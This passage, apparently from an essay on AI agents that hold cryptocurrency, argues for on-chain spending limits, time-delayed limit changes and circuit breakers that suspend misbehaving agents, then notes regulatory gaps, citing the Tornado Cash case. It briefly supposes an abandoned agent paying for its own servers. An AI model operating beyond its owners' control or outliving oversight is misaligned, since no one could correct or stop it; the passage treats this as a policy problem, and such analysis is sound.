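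It is better to limit damage in advance than to rely on reputation scores, which respond too slowly. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has hurt someone, and its owner can start again under a new name. Allen and colleagues suggest building spending limits into the blockchain, along with circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it behaves unusually. Suppose an agent manages $1 million, and an attacker controls it for six hours before anyone notices. Without a spending limit, the attacker could take all the money. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the attacker could take at most $20,000, even if the six hours include midnight.

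If the owner can raise the limit at any time, so can an attacker who steals the owner's key. If nobody can change it, a mistake in the limit is permanent. A sensible compromise might be to let the owner raise it after a delay of a few days, which leaves time to notice a theft.

Regulators and courts may also struggle to find someone responsible. US financial rules mostly apply to businesses that exchange or transmit money for others, and an agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly may not use any such business. In the case against a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, prosecutors argued that keeping the service going amounted to running a business, not merely writing code. The same argument could apply to someone who maintains an agent and pays for its servers. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that pays for its own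 servers after its creator has abandoned it.
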